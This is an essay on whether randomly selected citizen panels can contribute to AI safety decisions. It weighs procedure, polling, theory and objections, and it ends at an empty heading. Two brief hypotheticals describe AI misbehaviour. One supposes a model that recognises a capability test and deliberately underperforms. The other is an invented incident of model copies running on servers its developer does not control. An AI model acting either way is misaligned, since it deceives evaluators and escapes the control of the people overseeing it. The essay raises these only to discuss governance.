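# Citizen deliberation on AI safety: whether ordinary people add substance to the debate, and what their input changes in policy

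## What citizen deliberation is and how it came to be applied to AI

Citizen deliberation is a way to get advice from the public. Organisers select a group of ordinary people, largely by lottery, give them time and evidence to study an issue, and ask them to reach a judgement together. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Its members do not represent a party or a profession, and most know little about the subject when they arrive. The commissioning body, which sets up the group and receives its report, is usually a public authority, but charities and companies have also commissioned them.

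In recent years several of these groups have taken up artificial intelligence. Some of their questions concern AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through present misuse and failures or a possible loss of human control. People dispute whether a few dozen participants with no technical training can add anything to decisions about AI safety, and whether decision-makers take any notice of them. Much of the dispute depends on details of procedure.

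### How a mini-public works

The commissioning body first frames the question, which practitioners call the remit. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in a 2020 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), advise asking a question that is open enough to allow many answers and that states the trade-off involved. "How do we keep AI safe?" would fail that test because answering it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. "What should a company have to prove before it releases a more capable model, if the proof takes months?" would probably pass. The study also reproduces a checklist that rules out issues that are solely technical or need an immediate response. Some parts of AI safety seem to fall into these categories, such as designing a test for dangerous capabilities or repairing a flaw that attackers are already using.

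Sortition, or selection by lottery, usually has two stages. Organisers first write to a large random sample of the population, inviting them to take part. They then draw a second time from those who volunteer, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on age, sex, region and some measure of income or education. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), organisers usually send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations and select a final group of 30 to 200 people.

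The result is less random than it sounds, because the second draw includes only people who replied to the letter. Quotas for age and schooling correct for this only to the extent that opinions vary with age and schooling. For this reason, Climate Assembly UK added a quota in 2020 for how concerned people were about climate change. A panel on AI could do the same with concern about AI. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that an organiser who corrects the balance of opinion invites suspicion of having fixed the outcome. Of the 172 processes for which they had data on payment, 44% paid their members and 43% offered nothing at all. Other research suggests that payment brings in younger and poorer people who would otherwise stay away.

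The members then learn about the issue. They typically receive a briefing pack, which one practitioners' handbook says should run to 50 to 200 pages, with the group covering it between them. They also question witnesses such as researchers, officials, companies, campaigners and people whom the decision would affect. Experts attended in 79% of the 157 processes with data on this stage, but members had the right to call for further information or choose their own witnesses in only 35%. Whoever picks the witnesses has a good deal of power over which opinions members come to see as reasonable, and experts on AI disagree widely. The volume of material is another difficulty. The Irish Citizens' Assembly received 13,075 submissions on abortion, and its organisers gave members a random sample of 300.

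Discussion alternates between small tables and the full group. Facilitators keep confident participants from taking over and encourage shy ones to speak. They are supposed to have no stake in the result and to keep their own views to themselves. The aim is deliberation in a fairly strict sense. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021) defines deliberation as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives in search of common ground. It distinguishes this from debate, where the aim is to win; bargaining, where people trade concessions; and dialogue, where people seek mutual understanding without having to decide anything.

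Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. A common rule of thumb is that a proposal should go into the report only if about 80% of members can live with it, and a minority report may record proposals that fell short. Members often write the text themselves, but a secretariat wrote the Irish assembly's report for members to check, and lawyers helped the French climate convention of 2019–20 put its proposals into language suitable for parliament. Agreement tends to be high. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of proposals won the support of more than 90% of members. This may be because people find more common ground than politicians do, or because groups soften their drafts until few members object, and the vote totals alone don't show which.

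The group gives its report to the commissioning body. The recommendations are almost always advisory. The OECD considers it good practice for the commissioning body to answer each one and give its reasons, a step known as a formal response.

The average process in the 2020 study met for 3.7 days spread over 6.6 weeks, and most took six or seven months including preparation and recruitment. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days for a group to produce informed recommendations. The average is slightly below that, but it includes some shorter formats with more modest aims.

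### Assemblies, juries and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public, usually of 40 to 150 people, that meets over several sessions and votes on recommendations. A citizens' jury is usually 12 to 30 people who hear witnesses and answer a set question. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing and small-group discussion, and then survey them again. This measures how opinions changed, which is valuable to researchers, but the participants write no joint report and the poll gives them no way to propose something the questionnaire left out.

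The averages below come from *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in the same OECD study. They include the consensus conference, a Danish format important to the subject's history.

| Format | People per panel | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
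| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | One sitting | Opinions before and after |

The figures for assemblies rest on only six cases, all in Canada and Ireland. Practitioners also use the names loosely, and the OECD reclassified five self-described assemblies as juries because of their design. A "citizens' assembly on AI" may therefore involve anything from a couple of weekends to a year of work, and it is worth checking how many days it met and how many people took part before giving its conclusions any weight.

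### What polls and open comments leave out

A survey takes a few days and is less trouble to run than a citizen deliberation. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% said AI development was too fast, 8% said it was too slow, and about a quarter said the pace was roughly right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. A mini-public is too small to measure opinion this precisely, since even a perfectly random group of 40 people would have a margin of about 15 points.

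The poll does not show what the 64% would accept in exchange for a slower pace. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for government policy to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought so of protecting workers. Most thought the same of growing the economy, and about half of promoting innovation. Respondents could rate all of these aims highly because they did not have to choose between them. A legislator also cannot tell from the answer "too fast" what worries people. Among those interviewed for the article, a truck driver in Minnesota put job losses first, while a science teacher in Utah spoke of children and privacy. A rule that slowed the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might do little to address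 either person's concerns.

Other surveys show the same gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want AI development to slow down, but that most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. A person can consistently want both, for instance if China slows too, but the two answers give little help to a government that has to choose between them. The format of the question also matters. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% answered "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC survey, but 16% chose "not sure" and only 19% "about the right pace". Some of those who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right may have had no view.

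Polls can measure how people weigh some trade-offs. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between careful development, which eight in ten preferred, and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, which two in ten preferred. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Pollsters can test one trade-off at a time in this way, provided they have thought of it beforehand. But respondents cannot ask whether the $5 is realistic, hear from someone who lives beside a data centre, or suggest that the company pay instead.

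An open call for comments does allow suggestions of that kind. Anyone may write in, at any length, and the best submissions are better informed than anything a lay panel will produce. But Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė summarise research showing that people who take part in open consultations are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, and that organised interests with the most to lose tend to dominate. Participants also do not have to read each other's submissions or reconcile them.

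Mini-publics are meant to show what a cross-section of the public would think after studying and debating the issue, which neither of the other methods does. Applying their conclusions to the wider public is an inference, because after several days of briefing the members are no longer typical of the public they came from, and organisers can rarely test whether other citizens would have reached the same conclusion.

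### Who decides about AI safety now

The companies that build frontier models currently make the most consequential decisions. They choose what to train, which dangers to test for, and when a model is safe enough to release. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test some of these models, largely by agreement with the companies. Regulators enforce what rules exist, the broadest of which is the European Union's AI Act. Legislatures write and revise those rules, and Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Colorado has already repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. International summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, have produced declarations and voluntary commitments.

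These actors disagree with each other. Leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, the Los Angeles Times reports, while President Donald Trump has resisted one because he fears losing ground to China. The public has no clear favourite among them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job on AI, and voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee the technology.

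### From gene technology to AI

Ancient Athens used selection by lot, and so did Venice in choosing its doge. The modern revival began in the 1970s, when Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States and Peter Dienel devised a similar format, the planning cell, in Germany. The Danish Board of Technology brought the approach to technology in 1987, when it held the first consensus conference. It adapted an American practice from the 1960s, in which experts assessed a new technology among themselves, by having lay people deliberate instead. About 16 citizens spent a preparatory weekend drawing up questions, then cross-examined a panel of scientists, practitioners and policymakers, wrote their conclusions, and presented them to experts and politicians with the press present. James Fishkin's deliberative poll followed in 1988.

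Organisers applied the format to the controversies of the day. In 1999 a consensus conference of fourteen people on gene technology in the food chain asked for a Gene Technology Office to ensure that modified foods were labelled, and for a licence fee on the companies that sold them. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 people for a three-day deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Britain held many citizens' juries around the turn of the century, but Česnulaitytė records that they earned a poor reputation for both design and impact, and that their use more or less stopped around 2008. The practice recovered there a decade later, often under the name "assembly". By 2023 the OECD's database of deliberative bodies worldwide held more than 600 examples, according to People Powered's *OECD deliberative democracy database* (2023).

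Citizen deliberation came to AI partly through digital policy. Canada held citizens' assemblies on digital technology and democratic expression from 2020 to 2022, and Petit (2025) describes how digital technology became a topic for the European Union's transnational panels while EU institutions were making policy in the same field. After the release of ChatGPT, deliberations turned to AI itself. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, ran "alignment assemblies" with Anthropic and OpenAI on what the public wants from AI, and the People's Panel on AI met in Britain around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2024 Belgium, then holding the EU presidency, convened what Democracy Technologies calls the first EU-level citizens' assembly on AI, with members as young as 16. American exercises now include a civic assembly in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah.

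Many of these groups have considered how AI is used. A jury in the German state of Baden-Württemberg made nine recommendations on public involvement in state-funded AI research (*Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research*, 2025). *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether an AI system should distribute electricity during brownouts. Such questions are close to daily life and involve clear conflicts of values. It is far from obvious that success with them carries over to questions about releasing a frontier model, where the danger may be hypothetical and the evidence confidential.

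### Where the positions part

Supporters hold that lay judgement belongs in AI safety decisions because how much risk to run, and for whose benefit, is a question of values on which engineers have no special standing. Rose describes a division of labour in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out the implementation. Opponents would leave such decisions to experts and elected governments, because experts understand the systems and voters can remove a government, whereas nobody can remove a panel drawn by lot. Other critics, whose complaint goes back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, care less about who takes part than about what happens to the panel's report. They think lay input counts only when power-holders are bound to answer it, and that anything less risks participation-washing, the use of public involvement to legitimise a decision that it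 could not have changed.

The most obvious point of disagreement is competence, or whether people can say something of substance about a technical field after four days of study. Influence is harder to judge, because whether a policy matches a panel's report is a separate question from whether the report made a difference. An authority may cite the report and even adopt a matching policy that was coming anyway. A third issue is scale and speed. A mini-public usually speaks for one country or one city, while frontier models cross borders on the day of their release. It also takes about half a year, and a leading company may release more than one model in that time.

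## The case for giving ordinary people a part in AI safety decisions

The main arguments for bringing lay people into AI safety come from older disputes over nuclear plants, toxic waste and airport runways. Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out the usual version in a 1990 article. He thought standard methods of evaluating environmental risk reflected technocratic rather than democratic values, and gave three reasons for letting citizens take part. The normative reason is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. The substantive reason is that lay people notice things experts miss. The instrumental reason is that the public is more likely to trust a decision if ordinary people helped make it. The US National Academies took up all three in their 1996 advice on handling risk.

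Supporters tend to combine these three arguments. Rose makes all three in a short passage on AI, saying that the public are the people the technology affects, that their concerns can help policymakers spot problems, and that their anxiety threatens adoption. Separating the arguments is useful because they rest on different premises and call for different kinds of panel.

### A say for the people who bear the risk

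The normative argument starts from the fact that AI safety decisions endanger people who were not consulted. Someone who has never used a frontier model could die in an epidemic that the model helped a terrorist start. The argument adds a moral premise, that people have a claim to a say in serious risks that others impose on them, and a political one, that existing institutions do not give them enough of a say. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* described a "participatory dilemma" much like the one citizens now face with AI. Citizens expected to influence decisions about risk, but at the national level they could usually do so only through interest groups and professional campaigners.

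Critics of this argument have to attack a premise, because bad advice from a panel would not refute it, any more than foolish votes refute the case for elections. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without consulting them, so the moral claim can hold only for risks above some size, though an AI catastrophe would presumably qualify. Critics can also argue that elected legislatures already give people a say.

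The public's claim to a say in AI safety decisions is easier to defend than giving that say to a small panel. If a country of 50 million people fills 40 seats by lot, each resident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a place, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else must then defer to strangers. Many of the people at risk also live abroad, one reason the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, have proposed a global assembly. The argument therefore shows at most that the public should have influence, and supporters need further reasons to prefer a lottery to a vote.

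### Where a safety threshold depends on values

The case for giving ordinary people a say is strongest on questions that technical knowledge cannot settle. Suppose a company can release one of two systems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 10,000 deaths, and the second has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one death. Multiplying probability by deaths gives each an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, so somebody who cares only about the average should be indifferent. Somebody who wants to avoid any death should choose the first system, which is 10,000 times less likely to kill anyone, while somebody who fears disasters large enough to overwhelm a society should choose the second, which cannot kill more than one person. Better measurement might show that the one-in-a-million figure is wrong, or that 10,000 simultaneous casualties would lead to more deaths by filling up the hospitals,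 but if the figures are right, it cannot show which system is worse.

Governments have answered this question differently. Dutch guidance on hazardous installations has held that an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely, while the usual British standard has been only ten times less likely. The two systems are about equally bad under the British rule, but the first is far worse under the Dutch rule. An engineer can apply either rule, but engineering gives no reason to prefer one.

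Other dangerous industries have at least written down how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. For instance, a company might tighten its security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a rule also depends on a view of how much risk is tolerable, but outsiders can't work out that level from the rule.

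A second judgement concerns who may bear the risk. An airline passenger chooses to fly and benefits from the journey. A frontier model can endanger people in countries where the company does not offer it, and people not yet born, while the profits go to shareholders. Two models could pose the same total risk but differ completely in who bears it and who benefits.

Another question is which benefits would justify the risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A delay might also harm people whose diseases the technology would have cured in the meantime, and survey respondents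 have no chance to debate how many there would be.

Noetel also compares the danger that expert forecasters see in AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This vivid comparison turns a modest chance of a single catastrophe into a steady daily death toll. Treating the two as equivalent is a value judgement, because it assumes that only the average number of deaths matters.

The choice of what to measure can determine whether a risk appears to rise or fall. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by accidental deaths per worker. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that whoever defines risk exercises power, and he wants the public to help assess risks as well as decide what to do about them. AI companies face a similar choice when they estimate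 marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies compare a model with human performance, while others use their own previous model or competitors' models. If every company measures against the latest release, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing.

This entanglement of facts and values is awkward for supporters as well as for experts. The division of labour that Rose describes, in which the public sets values and experts implement them, works only if facts and values can be separated. Harvey Brooks, a science-policy scholar whose work Fiorino discusses, thought they could not, and wanted experts and generalists to stay in continuous dialogue. If Brooks was right, experts cannot claim to be neutral, and a panel has to do more than name a tolerable level of risk. Its members would have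 to understand roughly how experts estimate that risk, which is a lot to ask of people who meet for four days.

### Who should set the thresholds

AI companies set most of the thresholds for frontier models and explain little about how they do it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. None of the companies stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures differ at least tenfold, and neither company documented how it had arrived at them.

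All of the twelve companies except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind received 10% for drawing on research and industry forums. The scores reflect only what companies had written down, so some may have consulted people without saying so. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is more critical, and argues that current practice weakens risk thresholds and so endangers national security.

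Most experts in a 2024 survey opposed letting companies alone set thresholds for advanced AI systems. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Governments alone scored −0.42, and governments together with companies scored −0.03. Only panels of stakeholders won clear support, at 1.08. Respondents also agreed strongly, at 1.54, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

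This gives only limited support to mini-publics. The panels in the survey would bring together governments, companies, academics, campaigners and the people whom AI affects, which is closer to a negotiation than to a jury. None of the statements on who should set thresholds mentioned selection by lottery. On the question of who should provide input, the general public scored lowest at 0.66, behind academics (1.43), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some respondents doubted that lay people knew enough to contribute. Many respondents came from an expert network attached to the OECD and may well rate expertise highly, but the doubt is about competence, so it challenges Fiorino's second argument.

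### What lay people might notice

The substantive argument is that lay participation improves decisions. Its assumptions are that experts leave out things that matter, that lay people know about some of them or would think to ask about them, and that a panel can get these points into the decision.

The sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, is a standard case of ordinary people knowing things that experts missed. After fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached the hills in 1986, government scientists expected restrictions on sheep sales to last about three weeks. They based this on clay soils, which lock in radioactive caesium. The upland soils were peaty, so the grass kept taking up the caesium, and the last restrictions did not end until 2012. The farmers knew the land and how their flocks grazed it, and they could see faults in the scientists'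 field trials, but officials were slow to listen.

But the farmers were not a random sample of the public. They had something to add because they had spent their lives with sheep. The nearest equivalents for AI might be teachers, hospital staff or content moderators whose work a system has changed, and a lottery would pick few of them. It is also unclear who has equivalent experience when the danger is a model that escapes human control. The Cumbrian case therefore supports inviting people with relevant experience as witnesses more than it supports selecting participants by lottery.

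Randomly selected members of the public may help by asking about things that specialists take for granted, especially when the specialists disagree. Noetel reports that expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, while estimates from AI researchers and company heads range from 2% to 25%. Brooks suggested lay juries for technical disputes because jurors can question the experts at length and lobbyists can't reach them. He would have used juries only when an appeal from the experts became necessary. A jury can find out why the forecasters disagree and whether a proposed rule would make sense on either view, but it can't discover which forecast is right.

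One could test the substantive argument by comparing what panels say with what experts had already published. If panels on AI repeatedly raised nothing new, the argument would fail for AI, even if it held in Cumbria. Panels that only ranked familiar concerns in a different order would be harder to classify, because they would tell decision-makers something about the public's values, as the normative argument requires, without noticing anything experts had missed.

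### The argument from diversity

Landemore (2012), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, makes the bolder claim that, other things being equal, a larger and more inclusive group reasons better because its members think in different ways ("more is smarter"). Since only so many people can deliberate together, she concludes that an assembly should select its members at random, which brings in a cross-section of the population's ways of thinking. If she is right, lay members would improve a decision even without special experience of the subject.

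Theorists have looked to mathematics for support, including Condorcet's jury theorem, which Landemore's *Democratic Reason* places in the background to this debate. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98% of the time. However, the members of a mini-public are not independent, because they hear the same witnesses and talk to each other, so one misleading witness can mislead most of them. And if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

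Landemore relies chiefly on a result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, known as the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem, which does allow people to build on each other's ideas. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) warns that the informal versions written for democratic theorists are inaccurate, so the conditions deserve some care. There is a finite set of possible solutions, and each solution x has a value V(x). Each person starts from some solution x and improves it until they get stuck, at a solution written φ(x). The theorem makes these assumptions:

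- Nobody makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) is at least V(x).
- Nobody reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, somebody in the population can improve on it.
- One type of person has the highest average score.

Under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random from a large enough pool will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. A very large pool contains many copies of the single best performer, so the top performers all get stuck in the same places. The random group is likely to include someone who can move on from each of those places.

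In an invented example, four policies are worth 0, 4, 8 and 10 points. An expert can move from either of the two worst policies to the one worth 8, but no further. Ana can move from 0 to 4 and from 8 to 10, but is stuck at 4. Tom can only move from 4 to 10.

| Starting policy | Two identical experts | Ana alone | Tom alone | Ana and Tom together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
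| 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 8.5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Ana and Tom are each worse than the expert, but together they always find the best policy. The expert and Ana would too, since she can take over where the expert stops. The example therefore supports mixed groups and gives no reason to leave experts out. It also assumes that the second expert is a copy of the first, but people who estimate the same risk at anything from 2% to 25% do not all think alike.

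*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers counterexamples that arise when one drops assumptions such as a unique best performer. It also argues that the mathematics, if it applied to politics at all, would support a form of rule by the knowledgeable. That conclusion is understandable because the theorem assumes that everyone is competent enough never to make a solution worse. A lay panel that endorsed a plausible but harmful safety rule would violate that assumption.

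The theorem also cannot apply to a yes-or-no question. It assumes that no one person can find the best solution from every starting point, but when there are only two options, anyone who can improve on the worse one can do so. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a company should release a given model, although it might still apply to the design of a testing regime, where there are many options to combine.

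*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* (Benson, 2021) raises an objection that is more damaging for AI safety. Landemore's approach makes what Benson calls an "oracle assumption". When Ana proposes the policy worth 10 points, everyone recognises that it beats the one worth 8, as if an oracle had told them. In complex political problems, people often can't tell which of two proposals is better, and a group that can't recognise a good idea may gain little from having a member who thinks of it. Suppose a panel member suggests six more months of testing before a release. The other members can't tell how good the suggestion is, and they may never learn, because a year without a disaster could result from a wise rule or from good luck.

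Benson still sees value in diversity. His own model works without an oracle and relies on diminishing returns, so the tenth person who thinks in a certain way adds less than the first person who thinks in another. On this model, deliberation keeps some of its value even for complex problems, and sortition captures the benefits of diversity better than elections or rule by the knowledgeable. But Benson concludes that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative. A government might, for example, appoint a body of engineers, biologists, nurses and insurers precisely because they think differently.

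The theorem also assumes that everyone shares a scale of value. In the choice between the two systems with an expected toll of 0.01 deaths, people disagree about the scale itself, and greater skill at finding options that score well on a given scale will not resolve that. Diversity may improve the search for workable safety rules, but supporters must return to the normative argument when the choice is how much risk to run.

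### Whether the trust argument requires influence

Companies and ministers probably find the instrumental argument the most attractive, because they want public acceptance. It holds only if AI policy needs that acceptance, lay participation increases it, and the effect extends to people who did not take part.

Public trust in technology companies is low, but a lay panel is not necessarily the remedy. In Noetel's survey, 23% of Australians trusted these companies to ensure AI safety, and 32% named distrust of the companies as something that stopped people using AI. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust, and none of these requires a lay panel. Fiorino also recounts Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's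 airport, in which people trusted the experts who supported their own position. If people judge panels the same way, a panel will mostly reassure those who already agreed with its conclusion.

Even if participation does build trust, the instrumental argument may justify only the appearance of influence. Suppose a minister who has already decided on a licensing rule convenes a panel, thanks its members, quotes the passages that agree with the rule and ignores the rest. If this participation-washing reassured the public, it would satisfy the instrumental argument. By that argument, it would even be better than giving the panel real influence, because the minister would not have to compromise on the rule.

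Supporters can reply that people see through such exercises. The members know what they recommended, and if the report is public, journalists can compare it with the policy. Disappointed members may then leave trust lower than if nobody had asked them, because the exercise raised expectations that the institution did not meet, as in Fiorino's participatory dilemma. This prediction is reasonable, but it depends on people noticing. Most citizens will never read the report, and this argument gives a minister who expects to escape notice no reason to behave differently.

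Another reply is that trust is worth having only when it is deserved. Public confidence in an unsafe model adds to the danger, because people will rely on the model when they should not. On this view, participation should earn trust by making decisions better or fairer, and a sham panel does neither. This reply does justify giving panels real influence, but it relies on the substantive and normative arguments to do so. A body that commissions a panel only to gain public trust has no reason to change its plans when the panel disagrees, unless it expects the public to find out that it ignored the panel.

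## The case for leaving AI safety to experts and elected governments

Opponents of lay panels can accept that AI safety involves value judgements, such as how much risk to tolerate, and that the public should have some influence over them. They doubt that a group drawn by lot is the right way to provide it. One argument is that a few days of briefing do not equip people to judge technical evidence, and that the process may be slow, insecure or easy to rig. Another is that the public did not choose the panel's members and cannot remove them. Critics often combine these arguments, but the first supports leaving decisions to engineers and regulators, who are also unelected, and the second supports leaving them to parliaments, where most members know little more about AI than a lay panel does.

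### Technical judgement and urgent decisions

Much of AI safety work involves interpreting ambiguous evidence. Suppose testers ask a new model to help with a dangerous piece of laboratory work, and it fails. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Telling these explanations apart takes experience with such systems. A member of a citizens' panel can ask witnesses which explanation is most likely, but has little basis for judging between them if they disagree.

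Greater numbers do not give lay people an advantage over experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that a committee of experts can appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem just as the public can. A majority of eleven experts who are each right 80% of the time is right almost 99% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of 101 lay voters who are each right 60% of the time. Members of either group may well share the same mistakes, experts because they trained in the same few companies and lay panel members because they heard the same witnesses.

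A more careful version of the objection depends on which parts of the work suit lay people. Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented incident in which a company discovers copies of its model running on servers it does not control.

| Task | Role for a citizens' assembly | In the invented incident |
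|---|---|---|
| Articulating values | Well suited | Says beforehand how much disruption is worth bearing to contain a runaway model |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Poorly suited | Leaves engineers to find out how the copies spread |
| Choosing an emergency response | Helps set limits in advance, within which officials act | Says beforehand whether officials may shut a data centre that also serves hospitals |
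| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Well suited | Judges afterwards whether officials kept to the limits |

Xiyue would not have assemblies diagnose incidents, because diagnosis is urgent, requires specialised knowledge and may involve details that are dangerous to share. Xiyue adds that citizens can still grasp the basics of an incident. The essay's model for assemblies' work on values is the French climate convention, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should bear the burden.

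Legislatures already do something similar when they pass emergency-powers laws in calm periods for officials to use later. The limits are hard to write. "Keep any shutdown proportionate" would leave officials to decide almost everything during the emergency, while "never shut a data centre that serves a hospital" might prevent them from containing the model. Reviewing the response also depends on diagnosis more than the table implies, because judging whether officials acted reasonably requires some idea of what the engineers could have known at the time. Xiyue argues from the nature of the tasks and gives no example of an assembly that set limits for an AI emergency, so it is unclear whether an assembly would set better limits than a parliamentary committee.

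Urgency favours only some kinds of expert body. *Institutional Coordination for AI Governance* argues that generative AI took regulators by surprise and that their step-by-step procedures cannot keep up with it. An incident calls for a standing team with the authority to act that day, and an ordinary regulator that must consult before issuing an order may be little more use than a citizens' assembly.

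### Dangerous information and the power to steer

An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread. For instance, a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack might help the next attacker. Governments protect such material by vetting the people who see it. Members of a mini-public have not been vetted, and they go home between sessions, often for several weeks. Vetting them would probably remove people with criminal records or close ties abroad, and the group would no longer resemble the population.

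Organisers could give panel members a summary instead. They might learn that a model gave a novice substantial help with a weapon, but not what the help was. That would be enough for many decisions about acceptable risk, and most legislators have to work from summaries too. But the members would depend on whoever wrote the summary, quite possibly the company or agency whose judgement they were meant to check.

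Some people worry that even sharing the general argument about AI risk is hazardous. *World Citizen Assembly About AI Announcement*, a forum post, warns that some who learn about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) take them as a reason to join the race to build it. This risk seems minor for a panel of 40 people who lack the computing resources to build it, especially as newspapers carry the same arguments.

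Steering is a more serious worry, because organisers can do it without saying anything false. A briefing could describe a 5% risk of catastrophe as a 95% chance that all goes well, or it could use Noetel's comparison with airliners crashing every day. A panel's conclusion might depend on which description it saw. Organisers can also steer a panel through its remit. A panel asked "What safeguards should accompany the release of more capable models?" would start from the assumption that companies will release them.

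Organisers can also leave a danger off the agenda. In February 2025 the French organisation Missions Publiques announced an international coalition for citizens' assemblies on AI. According to the same forum post, the programme of a pilot in Paris mentioned safety only vaguely. Members can hardly advise on a loss of human control if no speaker raises it. The post recommended that people who work on AI safety speak in public, and that anyone who took part coordinate with experts to correct common errors. A company that wanted fewer rules could give its supporters similar advice.

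Random selection protects against some of this. Even Cristina Lafont, a leading critic of giving mini-publics power, credits the lottery with preventing capture by politicians and organised interests (*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, 2017). A lobbyist cannot easily get onto a panel but may still be called as a witness. Organisers can reduce this danger by having opposing sides jointly approve the briefing and by letting members call their own witnesses, which most past processes did not allow.

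Ministers and regulators can also be steered, since they learn about frontier models largely from officials, lobbyists and the companies that build them. But they have staff and several years to notice a slanted briefing. A citizens' panel has only a few weekends, so it depends much more on its organisers' honesty.

### How far citizens can decide values and leave the rest to experts

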